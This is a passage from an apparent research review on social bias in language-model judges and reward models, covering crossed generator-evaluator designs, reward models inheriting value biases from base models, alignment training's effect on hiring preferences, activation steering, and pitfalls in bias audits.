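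A judge that recognises a stereotype can still score unfairly. Suppose two stories about an office assistant are equally good, but the assistant is a woman in one and a man in the other. If the judge marks down the story about the woman because it recognises a stereotype, it fails the invariance test, with a score gap in the opposite direction. One story with a female office assistant is not necessarily biased, and a human author who wrote it from experience would lose marks for a pattern in other people's texts.

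Researchers could test how recognizing stereotypes relates to scoring by giving a model the same pair of stories in two separate sessions, once to grade their quality and once to identify any stereotypes. If the model identifies a stereotype in one story but still grades that story higher, the higher grade is not due to a failure to recognize the stereotype. Researchers could then add an instruction about stereotypes to the grading prompt to test whether the model can use this ability when scoring, as the models in *StereoTales* partly did when writing.

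### Crossing generators with evaluators

When one model scores another's text, a difference in scores between groups could come from either model. In *FairI Tales*, Llama 3.3 70B was one of the models tested, and it also judged all the generated texts, including on whether the models gave better advice to some groups than to others. Its verdicts agreed with human ones over 90% of the time in a sample, but the remaining errors could still favour certain groups.

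A crossed design has several models write answers and several models score all of them. For each combination of generator g and evaluator e, let the gap be the difference between the average scores of answers written for men and for women. It can be divided as follows:

gap(g, e) = c + G(g) + E(e) + I(g, e)

Here c is the average gap over all combinations. G(g) is the part that depends on who wrote the answers, E(e) is the part that depends on who scored them, and I(g, e) is specific to the combination. In this made-up example, positive gaps favour men:

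| | Scored by model A | Scored by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by model A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Written by model B | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Model A favours men more than model B does in both roles. As an evaluator, it gives scores with a gap in favour of men that is 0.2 points larger than model B's, whichever model wrote the answers. As a generator, it writes answers that produce a gap 0.2 points larger than model B's answers do, whichever model scores them. If the gap when model A scores its own answers were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the extra 0.3 would be specific to that combination and could come from self-preference or from a stereotype that the model both writes into its answers and scores highly.

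The grid cannot show how much of the average gap c comes from the writing and how much from the scoring. If both evaluators added 0.1 points to every answer for a man, all four numbers would rise by 0.1, but the same would happen if both generators wrote slightly better answers for men. To separate the two causes, researchers need human scores for the same answers, or a minimal-pair test in which the answer stays fixed and only the patient's or user's gender changes.

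#### A medical example

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used a crossed design to study medical advice. Three small models answered mental health questions from simulated patients, whose messages varied in gender, race and writing style. For example, a message might begin "I'm a male. I'm Black" and continue with a history of anorexia. Three small evaluators then labelled whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or get a test or a specialist referral, and checked for errors and omissions. The experiment produced about 29,000 answers and 684,000 evaluations.

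The evaluators' average agreement on the advice labels was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.118). Llama3-ChatQA labeled almost every answer as recommending both home care and a clinic visit, so its labels could show little difference between patients. On one set of answers, two evaluators gave opposite, statistically significant results for writing style. Messages with few details received advice to visit a clinic more often than detailed messages according to OLMo 2, but less often according to Qwen2.5. With only one evaluator, either result would have looked like a finding about the model that wrote the answers.

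The advice labels did not differ significantly by gender or race. This is weak evidence about evaluator bias, because the evaluator saw only the answer, not the patient's message, and could react to the patient's race only if the answer mentioned or hinted at it. The prompts for finding errors and omissions did include the patient's message, so they are a better test for such bias. Liu and colleagues report that results on these tasks depended on the combination of models, but they do not report whether any evaluator was consistently biased against a group. They also discarded answers that barely changed between patient descriptions, so the remaining ones may overstate how much the descriptions matter.

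The experiment cannot show whether the more biased generators are also the more biased evaluators, because Llama3-ChatQA was the only model in both roles. *StereoTales* has 23 models in both roles, but they rated statements and did not score each other's stories. A study of carry-over would need every model to write answers and score those of all the others. Excluding models' scores of their own answers would keep self-preference out of both measures. Researchers could then correlate G and E across models, though they would need dozens of models to detect a moderate correlation.

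## Experiments that trace evaluator bias to training and internal representations

Comparing finished models can show that two biases are correlated, but not where they come from. To find the source, researchers need to intervene, for example by training reward models on the same data from different base models, or by altering a model's internal state while it scores text. Comparing a model before and after a stage of training also helps locate the source.

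### Values that reward models take from their base models

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, so some of its preferences may come from pretraining rather than from its preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3.

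Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half were about the best thing and half about the worst. The words came from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary distinguishes *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), from *communion*, relationships with other people ("love", "friends"). Because reward models use different scales, the researchers compared the words' ranks rather than their raw scores.

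When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. A reward model that scored the word "love" highly regardless of the question would not show this reversal. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and a matter of degree. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

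A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on questions about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept their direction, so they may reflect the words more than the values.

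Christian and colleagues then checked whether the underlying language models differ in the same way. They calculated the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns when the models answer the questions themselves. Llama again ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions.

This compares writing with scoring, since the probability a model gives a one-word answer is how often it would write that answer. But the comparison covers only two model families, which would differ in the same direction on both tasks half the time even if writing and scoring were unrelated.

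#### The difference between two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues also describe the difference between Gemma and Llama as if reward training had turned one into the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually favours high-scoring answers but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The best possible result of such training has a known formula:

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

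Here π₁ is the probability of answer y to prompt x before training, π₂ is the probability afterwards, and r is the reward. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by π₁ and taking logarithms gives

log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x))

where c(x) = β · log Z(x). This *implicit reward* exists for almost any two language models, even if nobody trained one from the other. If π₁ is a chatbot before preference training and π₂ is the same chatbot afterwards, the formula yields the implicit rewards that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested for stereotypes.

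Suppose Gemma is model 1 and Llama is model 2, with these made-up probabilities for two answers to the question about the greatest thing:

| Answer | Gemma (π₁) | Llama (π₂) | log(π₂/π₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.79 |

With β = 1, the implicit reward for "Freedom" is 2.48 higher than for "Love". The term c(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. As a check, Gemma's odds of "Freedom" against "Love" are 1 to 8, and multiplying them by exp(2.48), about 12, gives Llama's odds of 3 to 2.

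The raw log ratio can be large even for tokens that neither model is likely to write. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, far above that of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In the example, "Freedom" then scores 0.31, "Love" −0.21 and the meaningless token almost zero.

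With the models' real probabilities, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. These scores come from the same kind of word probabilities as before, so they are not separate evidence that reward models inherit anything, but they suggest that, for this question, the difference in values is among the largest between the two families.

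#### Holding the preference data constant

The evidence so far doesn't show whether the reward models differ because of their base models or their preference data. To separate these two causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both.

With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. The researchers also trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and overcoming it seemed to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

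Even extensive training did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the other two models did not close after 100,000 training pairs. Two reward models from another developer, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences.

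This is the best evidence that an evaluator can inherit a preference, because only the starting model varied. The developers had already instruction-tuned the chat versions, but the word probabilities of the pretrained versions indicate that the difference arose before that tuning. The result is also consistent with partial inheritance, in which preference data change the strength of an inherited preference but not its direction. The main limitations are that the researchers trained only small models and scored only one-word answers.

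### From values to social groups

Christian and colleagues show that reward models inherit values, but they do not show that the models inherit stereotypes about groups. Scoring "love" above "freedom", for example, does not involve treating women and men differently.

There may be a connection to gender stereotypes, which also involve agency and communion. Christian and colleagues cite research in which recommendation letters described women as more communal and less agentic than men. To find an inherited stereotype, however, a tester would have to compare the scores for "she is caring" and "he is caring", and do the same for "ambitious".

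The researchers have published their reward models, so others could run this test without new training. They could score minimal pairs or StereoSet items with reward models that share preference data but have different base models. If the gender gaps differed, and the differences matched those in the base models' probabilities, this would be good evidence of an inherited stereotype.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same ten reward models, reports that they systematically undervalue references to social groups, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". In one Gemma-based model, the word "blacks" was among the lowest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing, close to "killers" and "rapist".

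The researchers suggest that harmlessness training may cause the bias. A reward model trained on preference data to reject hateful text could also learn to give low scores to any mention of the people it attacks. If so, the bias would come from the preference data rather than the base model. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing reward models trained with and without the harmlessness data. A low score for a group's name, given as an answer to an odd question, also does not show how the model would score a story about a member of that group.

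### What later training does to demographic preferences

Before a chat model serves as a judge, its developers train it to follow instructions and usually to produce answers that people prefer, which researchers often call *alignment training*. Comparing a pretrained model with its aligned version shows what this training changes.

For pronouns and occupations, instruction tuning changes the amount of gender bias more than its pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues found that it partly reduced occupational gender bias, but that the biases of pretrained and tuned models still correlated at more than 0.98. This may not hold for reward models, because they are fine-tuned for a specific task, scoring answers. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) lists several earlier studies in which bias in a pretrained model did not correlate with bias after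 task-specific fine-tuning.

#### Gender in written text

Alignment training can have a larger effect on longer text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied OLMo 7B, whose pretraining data are public. In a sample of that data, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. The researchers generated over three million texts about the same occupations with the pretrained model and two aligned versions.

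The pretrained model closely reproduced the gender proportions in its data and slightly exaggerated the shortage of women. The version trained on both instructions and preference data over-represented women in most occupations. Women's share increased less in jobs traditionally associated with men, so some of the original pattern remained. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the pretrained model completed sentences while the aligned versions answered questions.

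The preference data may explain this result. Both the preferred and the rejected answers mentioned men more often than women, but the imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. A reward model trained on the same pairs could learn to give slightly higher scores to text that mentions women, but Thaler and colleagues did not train one.

#### A hiring study of 29 models

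In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 20 aligned and nine pretrained models to make hiring decisions in 177 occupations. Each candidate's profile stated their qualifications, gender, race and disability status. When candidates were otherwise identical, aligned models selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability.

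Human employers behaved differently in the earlier field experiments that the researchers use for comparison. Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, and disabled applicants received 41% fewer than non-disabled ones.

To isolate the effect of alignment training, the researchers compared ten pairs of models, each with a pretrained model and an aligned model of the same architecture. The table gives their results, converted to differences in selection rates.

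| Group | Pretrained models | Aligned models | Reported change in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | about +3% | about +13% | +396% |
| Black candidates | about +2% | about +10% | +413% |
| Disabled candidates | about −3% | about −8% | +152% |

Alignment training enlarged weak preferences that the pretrained models already had, and it did not reverse the average direction of any of these effects. But the pretrained models also gave almost no weight to qualifications, and a model that chooses nearly at random cannot show much bias. After alignment training, the weights on qualifications were 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, the effects of gender and race were about five times as large, and the effect of disability was about 2.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, gender and race therefore became only slightly more important, and disability became less important.

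Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the public training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. In the safety part of its instruction data, 5.8% of samples mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Samples containing arguments for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. In the 32-billion-parameter version, alignment training shifted the last layer's contribution towards hiring women and Black candidates and slightly against hiring disabled candidates. Both findings fit the idea that the models treat disabled candidates worse because the training data contain fewer arguments for their equal standing. Retraining the model with more of these arguments would test this directly.

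This study concerns decisions about people, so it applies to scoring text only by analogy. A model that favours a female applicant might not give a higher mark to an essay by a woman or a story about one. But in scoring too, alignment training may strengthen a group's effect on the model's judgement instead of removing it, and may do so unequally across groups.

#### Opposite results for race

The effect of alignment training on racial bias depends on the test. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the pretrained and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. Alignment training reduced the bias the model expressed when asked directly, but made the model more likely to associate the word "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons.

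This seems to conflict with the advantage for Black candidates in hiring, but the results may differ because some prompts indicate race more clearly than others. The paper argues that the aligned model reads the ambiguous words "black" and "white" as colours, and so does not apply what it has learned about racial bias. When the prompt used racially distinctive names instead, the stereotyped pairing appeared 38.5% of the time, below the neutral rate of 50%.

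If judges behave in the same way, an explicit label such as "the author is Black" could trigger caution, while an indirect cue in a story could trigger a stereotype. The effect of later training also varied. The dialect gap in the reward models differed in direction between the base and instruction-tuned starting points, and the gender gap in the raters widened after tuning. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that later training always changes bias in the same direction.

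### Directions that move a judge's scores

While a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, that represent the text so far. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies a bias and then add or subtract the pattern. If this changes the score the model gives the text, the pattern has some causal influence on the score.

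Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, applied this method to judges that scored answers from 1 to 10. They added seven kinds of irrelevant cue, such as a claim that most reviewers disliked the answer or an unnecessary citation. Negative cues lowered the scores given by all seven judges, by 0.36 points on average for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 points for Qwen3 14B.

The paper's "Diversity" cues describe the social identity of the answer's author. But its example of a negative label, "provided by an extremist", describes a person's views or conduct rather than a demographic group. A judge could have reasons to distrust an extremist that would not apply to a woman or an immigrant. In Llama 3.1 8B, negative identity labels lowered scores by 0.94 points on average and by about two points on BBQ questions. Labels naming a positively regarded group also lowered scores, by about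 0.2 points on average. Merely mentioning an identity may therefore lower an answer's score, as with the identity sentences in JudgeBiasBench.

To look inside the judges, the researchers compared the activations for the same answer with and without a cue. They used only cases in which the cue had clearly changed the score. From these differences they calculated a direction v, and then changed the activations h in one layer:

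h′ = h + αv

A positive α adds the bias direction and a negative α subtracts it. In experiments with three kinds of negative cue, adding the direction to the activations for a clean answer produced scores like those the judge gave to answers with the cue. Subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue returned the score to near its original level. Random directions of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect.

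The direction might have represented only "this answer deserves a low score", especially because the researchers had selected cases in which the score changed. To test this, they replaced the direction for one bias with the direction for another. The replacement shifted scores less than half as much as the correct direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times as much as a random one. The directions are therefore partly specific to the type of bias and partly shared, and the shared part could still be a general tendency to give low scores.

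The same directions helped predict which answers a cue would cause the judge to mark down. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, the predictor ranked a randomly chosen unfair verdict above a fair one 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text did so 63% of the time.

These results trace several scoring errors to the judge's internals, but they do not establish the source of demographic bias. They also provide no evidence about generator bias, because the experiments did not have the judges write anything.

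### Can a correction work in a second task?

If writing and scoring use the same internal representation of a group, a correction found in one task should work in the other. So far, researchers have tested this kind of transfer mainly between tasks that are much more alike than writing and scoring.

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) measures racial bias in two small chat models that decided on university admissions and job applications. The profiles did not state the applicants' race but included names that suggested it. Nguyen and Tan gave the same profile an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name and calculated how much the decisions varied, on a scale from 0 (equal treatment) to 50.

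Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce their bias. When Nguyen and Tan asked Gemma 2B not to discriminate, its bias in hiring more than doubled. They then searched its activations for a "race subspace", a set of directions in which replacing one applicant's values with another's changes the decision as swapping their names would. The best subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions and correctly predicted the effect of a swap in up to 85% of cases. Setting every applicant's values in the subspace to the average reduced Gemma's bias in admissions from 13.5 to 5.8.

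The next step was to apply the admissions subspace to new settings. The table compares averaging within this subspace with removing 500 random directions.

| New setting | Original bias | Race subspace averaged | Random directions removed | Change in acceptance rate with the race subspace averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | −37 points |
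| Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 | +21 points |

The transfer to hiring, which Nguyen and Tan count as a success, was modest because removing random directions had already produced most of the improvement. In the second setting, bias fell mainly because the model rejected almost everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging all the activations in the layer reduced bias almost as much, to 5.1, so the race subspace itself made little difference. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correction reduced bias in admissions but did not transfer meaningfully to any other setting.

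If switching to a bulleted list is enough to make a bias correction fail, a correction found while a model writes stories may well fail when the model grades them. The admissions correction failed even though the decisions presumably drew on the same learned associations in both formats, so such a failure would not prove that bias in writing and bias in grading have separate causes.

#### Removing a stereotype but keeping the knowledge

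A judge sometimes has to recognize which group a text concerns, for instance to detect that a translation uses the wrong gender. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether bias can be corrected without removing this ability. The study applied a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, to Gemma 2 9B. The model assigned group labels to names, where a label is often informative, and to professions, where it reflects a stereotype.

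Switching off the features with the most influence on racial labels for names reduced racial stereotypes about professions by 34%, while the accuracy of the labels fell by only about 2%. The same method reduced gender stereotypes by 6% and slightly increased accuracy. Although racial bias fell on average, it rose for janitors and carpenters. When the researchers used the method to try to correct bias in the model's assumptions about which degree each profession needs, that bias rose by 76%. A different way of selecting features reduced it by 31%.

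Recognising a group and stereotyping it can therefore be at least partly separate processes inside a model. But a correction has to suit the type of bias, and assigning labels to professions is a different task from writing or grading a story.

### What would show a shared cause?

The clearest evidence that a model's writing and scoring biases share a cause would be a change to one internal feature that alters both. For example, researchers could take the direction in a model's activations that leads it to make surgeons men in its stories. They would remove this direction while the model writes new stories, and also while it grades pairs of stories that differ only in the surgeon's gender. If the biases share a cause, the proportion of male surgeons and the score gap between paired stories should both shrink.

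The test would need several controls. Removing a random direction, or one tied to an unrelated stereotype, should have little effect. The model should still write coherent stories and distinguish good ones from bad ones, because a judge that gives every story a 7 would also show no score gap. It should also still identify which surgeon is a woman. Otherwise, the researchers may have removed its ability to recognise gender rather than the stereotype. Removing a direction found during grading should also change what the model writes.

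Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, came closest to this design. They derived a direction for perceived expertise from the difference between the activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and those for statements by novices. Adding this direction while a model answered professional questions made its answers harder to read, as if it were addressing an expert, and subtracting it made them simpler. Both effects appeared in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

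The same direction then changed decisions about 111 applicants for an IT job. The table gives the percentage whom each model would hire.

| Model | Direction subtracted | No change | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

So one internal feature can affect both a model's writing and its judgment of a person. However, adding the direction did not change Gemma 2 9B's hiring rate. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on perceived expertise than accepted ones, so the model seems to have relied mostly on other qualities in its ordinary decisions.

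The link to social bias is weaker. Fuentes and Mueller found that stating a user's gender, race or income could change the measured expertise, in ways that differed between models. Income also affected how hard the answers were to read, but gender and race largely did not, and hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can influence both tasks when researchers change it strongly, but not that stereotypes normally affect both tasks through it.

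No one appears to have published the full test for a social stereotype. The following table shows which kinds of output the interventions changed.

| Study | What the researchers altered | Written text | Decisions about people | Scores for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes and Mueller | Perceived expertise | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Nguyen and Tan | Race inferred from names | Not tested | Yes | Not tested |
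| Shan and Mueller | Features behind group labels | Labels only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | Responses to irrelevant cues | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |

Researchers could also look for a shared cause by changing the training data, a method that doesn't require an association to take the same internal form in different tasks. They would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with gender words swapped in half of the documents. They would then build a chatbot, a judge and a reward model from each, using the same later training for both pretrained models. If the swapped text reduced both the stereotypes in the chatbot's stories and the score gaps of the judge and the reward model, pretraining would be a common source of all three biases.

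*BERTScore is Unfair* ran the scoring half of this experiment on a small scale and found that pretraining on gender-swapped text reduced the gender gaps of two metrics. But BERT is not normally used to write text, so the study had no writing bias to compare with the scoring bias.

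## What biased scoring does to bias tests and to model training

Developers use language models' scores to audit chatbots for social bias and to train them. A biased evaluator can cause an audit to miss a chatbot's bias or find bias that does not exist, and using it in training can change what the chatbot writes.

### Why one judge is not enough

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives better career advice to men than to women. The chatbot answers the same questions for both, and a judge scores every answer from 1 to 5. Let G be the true difference in quality, where a positive number means better answers for men. Let E be the difference between the scores the judge gives to equally good answers for men and for women. The auditor sees only the sum:

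measured gap = G + E

If G is 0.3 and E is −0.3, the measured gap, G + E, is zero and the chatbot looks fair. If the answers are equally good (G = 0), the same judge produces a gap of −0.3, and a fair chatbot looks biased against men. Many combinations of G and E give the same measured gap, which statisticians call an *identification problem*. Collecting more answers only makes the estimate of the sum more precise.

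Comparing two chatbots with the same judge solves part of the problem. If the judge adds the same error, E, to both measured gaps, it cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. But auditors usually rank chatbots by how far their measured gaps are from zero. If E is −0.3, a chatbot with a true gap of 0.3 has a measured gap of 0 and ranks above a chatbot with no true gap, whose measured gap is −0.3.

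### Hiding the group from the judge

As with author labels, an auditor can hide the group from the judge, which should bring E close to zero. *With a Grain of SALT* (Arif, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to test four small Llama and Gemma models. The models wrote CVs, career advice and solutions to personal problems for people of different genders, religions and races. DeepSeek-R1 removed explicit mentions of the group and then chose the better of two texts. It judged each pair four times, twice in each order. People checked 90 of the edited texts and found only three that were incompletely edited.

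The bias score in this study is wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. On the three anonymised tasks, gender scores ranged from 0.60 in favour of women to 0.44 in favour of men, with no consistent direction. In a fourth task, a model wrote a debate between a man and a woman, and the winner was chosen with both genders still visible. All four models' scores on this task favoured women, by 0.56 to 0.68.

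Visible identities may explain part of this contrast, but writing a debate is also a different task from writing a CV. One could test this directly by judging the same texts with and without the identities. If the editing leaves quality unchanged, the difference between the two measured gaps estimates E.

Editing can also remove some of the bias the auditor is looking for. If a model's advice to a Muslim engineer is mostly about finding a prayer room, deleting the references to religion also deletes the stereotype. Editing does not remove other scoring errors either. Shorter answers won 62% to 77% of the career advice comparisons. They may have been better, but if a model wrote longer advice for women, a judge's preference for short answers would look like bias against women.

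### Checking the judge against people

Human ratings can provide a second measurement. If people find a gap of 0.3 in the same answers where the judge finds none, the judge's gap is 0.3 smaller than theirs. The raters may be biased too, so this difference may not equal the judge's actual error.

It is important to compare gaps as well as overall agreement. Arif and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 to 0.78 between DeepSeek-R1 and a human majority. If both choices are equally common, a kappa of 0.70 means the judge and the people agree on 85% of pairs. If the judge favoured the same group in all the remaining 15%, the bias score would shift by 0.30. Several gender scores on the anonymised tasks are smaller than that.

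*Decoding Biases* (Kumar, Sahay and colleagues, 2024), an early study, reported that GPT-4o agreed closely with people on gender bias. The researchers gave six models provocative statements, each in a male and a female version. GPT-4o rated the bias in each response from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the difference within pairs. Crowd workers judged whether the two responses conveyed different ideas, and said they did in 26% of pairs for Llama 2 7B and 5% for GPT-4. Apart from one tie, GPT-4o's average differences put the six models in the same order as the crowd workers' answers, while a measure based on the responses' sentiment did not.

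We can learn little about GPT-4o's own gender bias from this result. GPT-4o's average ratings of Llama 2 7B for the two versions differed by only 0.11, but the reported gap was 0.69, so the gap evidently ignores which version scored higher. A judge that was harsher on responses about one gender could therefore still rank the models correctly. The human ratings were also a weak standard, because the crowd workers agreed only slightly on questions about single responses (kappa of 0.01 to 0.20).

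Later work found that a judge can rank models very differently than other bias tests do. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models by their accuracy on BBQ, by a judge's ratings and by differences in the sentiment of their text. On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment. On gender, Flan-T5 XL came first with the judge and last on sentiment.

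The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rated answers from 0 (extremely biased) to 10, and a rating below 6 counted as biased. Some of its ratings were odd. Asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5 answered "They are competitive" and got a 7. A Llama model attributed the obsession to a mix of historical, social and psychological factors and got a 5, so its answer counted as biased although it generalises no more than Flan-T5's.

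The conflicting rankings do not show that the judge was at fault. BBQ accuracy also penalises a model for being too cautious, as when Llama answered "Not answerable" about a guest the text had described as rude. The three methods therefore measure partly different things, and with only five models, a few odd ratings can change the order. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models being rated, so self-preference could have affected the result.

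### When a panel of judges shares a bias

Using several judges helps if their biases are unrelated. Suppose a chatbot has a true gap of 0.3, and three judges have gaps of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The measured gaps are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which average to the correct value. If the judges instead had gaps of −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, the measured gaps would be −0.1, 0 and 0.1, which average to zero even though they agree more closely.

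Judges could realistically share a bias towards gender stereotypes, since most of the dedicated reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested leaned that way. Adding more such models to a panel would make a wrong result look more certain. A panel should therefore include judges with different base models and training data, and the auditor should still test each judge on minimal pairs.

#### Typing errors that judges read as bias

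Judges can also share an error unrelated to any social group. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, collected 3,822 model-written answers to questions that invite a stereotype. In one question, two named employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the model had to say who lacked stamina. Four judges decided whether each answer pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then introduced typing errors, informal spelling or missing punctuation and had the judges decide again.

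The table shows how often the verdicts changed when each word had a 30% chance of a typing error.

| Judge | From neither person to one of them | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand the whole answer to conclude that it points to neither person, but may need only one legible fragment to pick a name. The imbalance was largest in the least robust judges, and for GPT-5.4 it could be due to chance.

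Errors like these can distort a comparison between chatbots. Typos changed Llama's verdict on about 11% of the answers it had originally called neutral. Suppose two chatbots each write biased text 10% of the time, but one imitates casual spelling. If the judge catches all the biased text and also flags 11% of the casual chatbot's neutral text, it reports bias rates of 10% and about 20%. Averaging the rates from several judges would not remove the error if they all err in the same direction. A majority vote on each text would still help if the judges made their mistakes on different texts.

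The paper calls these changes fabricated bias, but they do not necessarily follow a stereotype. The two people in each question differ only in their names, which give no clue to traits such as disability. A judge may also have matched a misspelt name to the wrong option. The results therefore show that noise makes some judges commit to an answer too readily, not that it makes them prejudiced against a group.

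### Bias in judgments about bias

A judge model may correctly identify a text as prejudiced and still rely on stereotypes when reasoning about it. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *second-order bias*, meaning social bias in a judgment about social bias.

Mothilal and colleagues describe social bias as a misplaced entitlement, a definition that comes from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers argue that people are entitled to accept certain basic assumptions without evidence, because gathering evidence already depends on them. One example is that people are generally trustworthy. We could not confirm this by observing people who seem trustworthy without first assuming that such appearances are a good guide. Someone with a social bias may treat the assumption that only members of their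 own group are trustworthy as equally basic, but evidence about other people can refute it.

#### The reasoning task

The researchers gave models 2,457 prejudiced texts from five existing datasets. For each text, a model had to identify a person to whom it would be acceptable, using three logical conditions. The text is acceptable to a person if at least one of these holds:

- The person knows the text is true, or believes it and is entitled to believe it.
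- In the person's environment, people know the text to be true or can reasonably believe it.
- The text follows from other claims the person is entitled to accept.

In a separate task, the model identified a person to whom the text would be unacceptable, meaning none of the conditions holds. In both tasks it described the person with up to ten demographic attributes, such as gender, race and religion, or answered "Unknown".

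Given the claim that women are too emotional to lead, a model might answer that the person who accepts it is a man. Mothilal and colleagues treat "Unknown" as the only justified answer, because the prompt contains no information about that person. Even if men hold this view more often, this doesn't show that a particular person who holds it is a man.

The second-order bias score is the average number of attributes per text:

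score = α × μ

Here α is the share of texts for which the model describes someone, and μ is the average number of attributes per description. On the acceptability task, GPT-5.1 with reasoning described someone for 83% of texts and gave about 6.4 attributes per description, for a score of 5.33. The table gives scores for some of the models.

| Model | Acceptable to whom? | Unacceptable to whom? |
|---|---|---|
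| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 5.33 | 4.94 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning | 3.55 | 2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, reasoning | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, reasoning | 0.02 | 0.24 |

Reasoning increased the score for GPT-5.1 but lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo. Qwen almost never guessed who would accept a prejudiced text, but in 90% of cases it described someone who would reject the text.

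#### Which groups the models named

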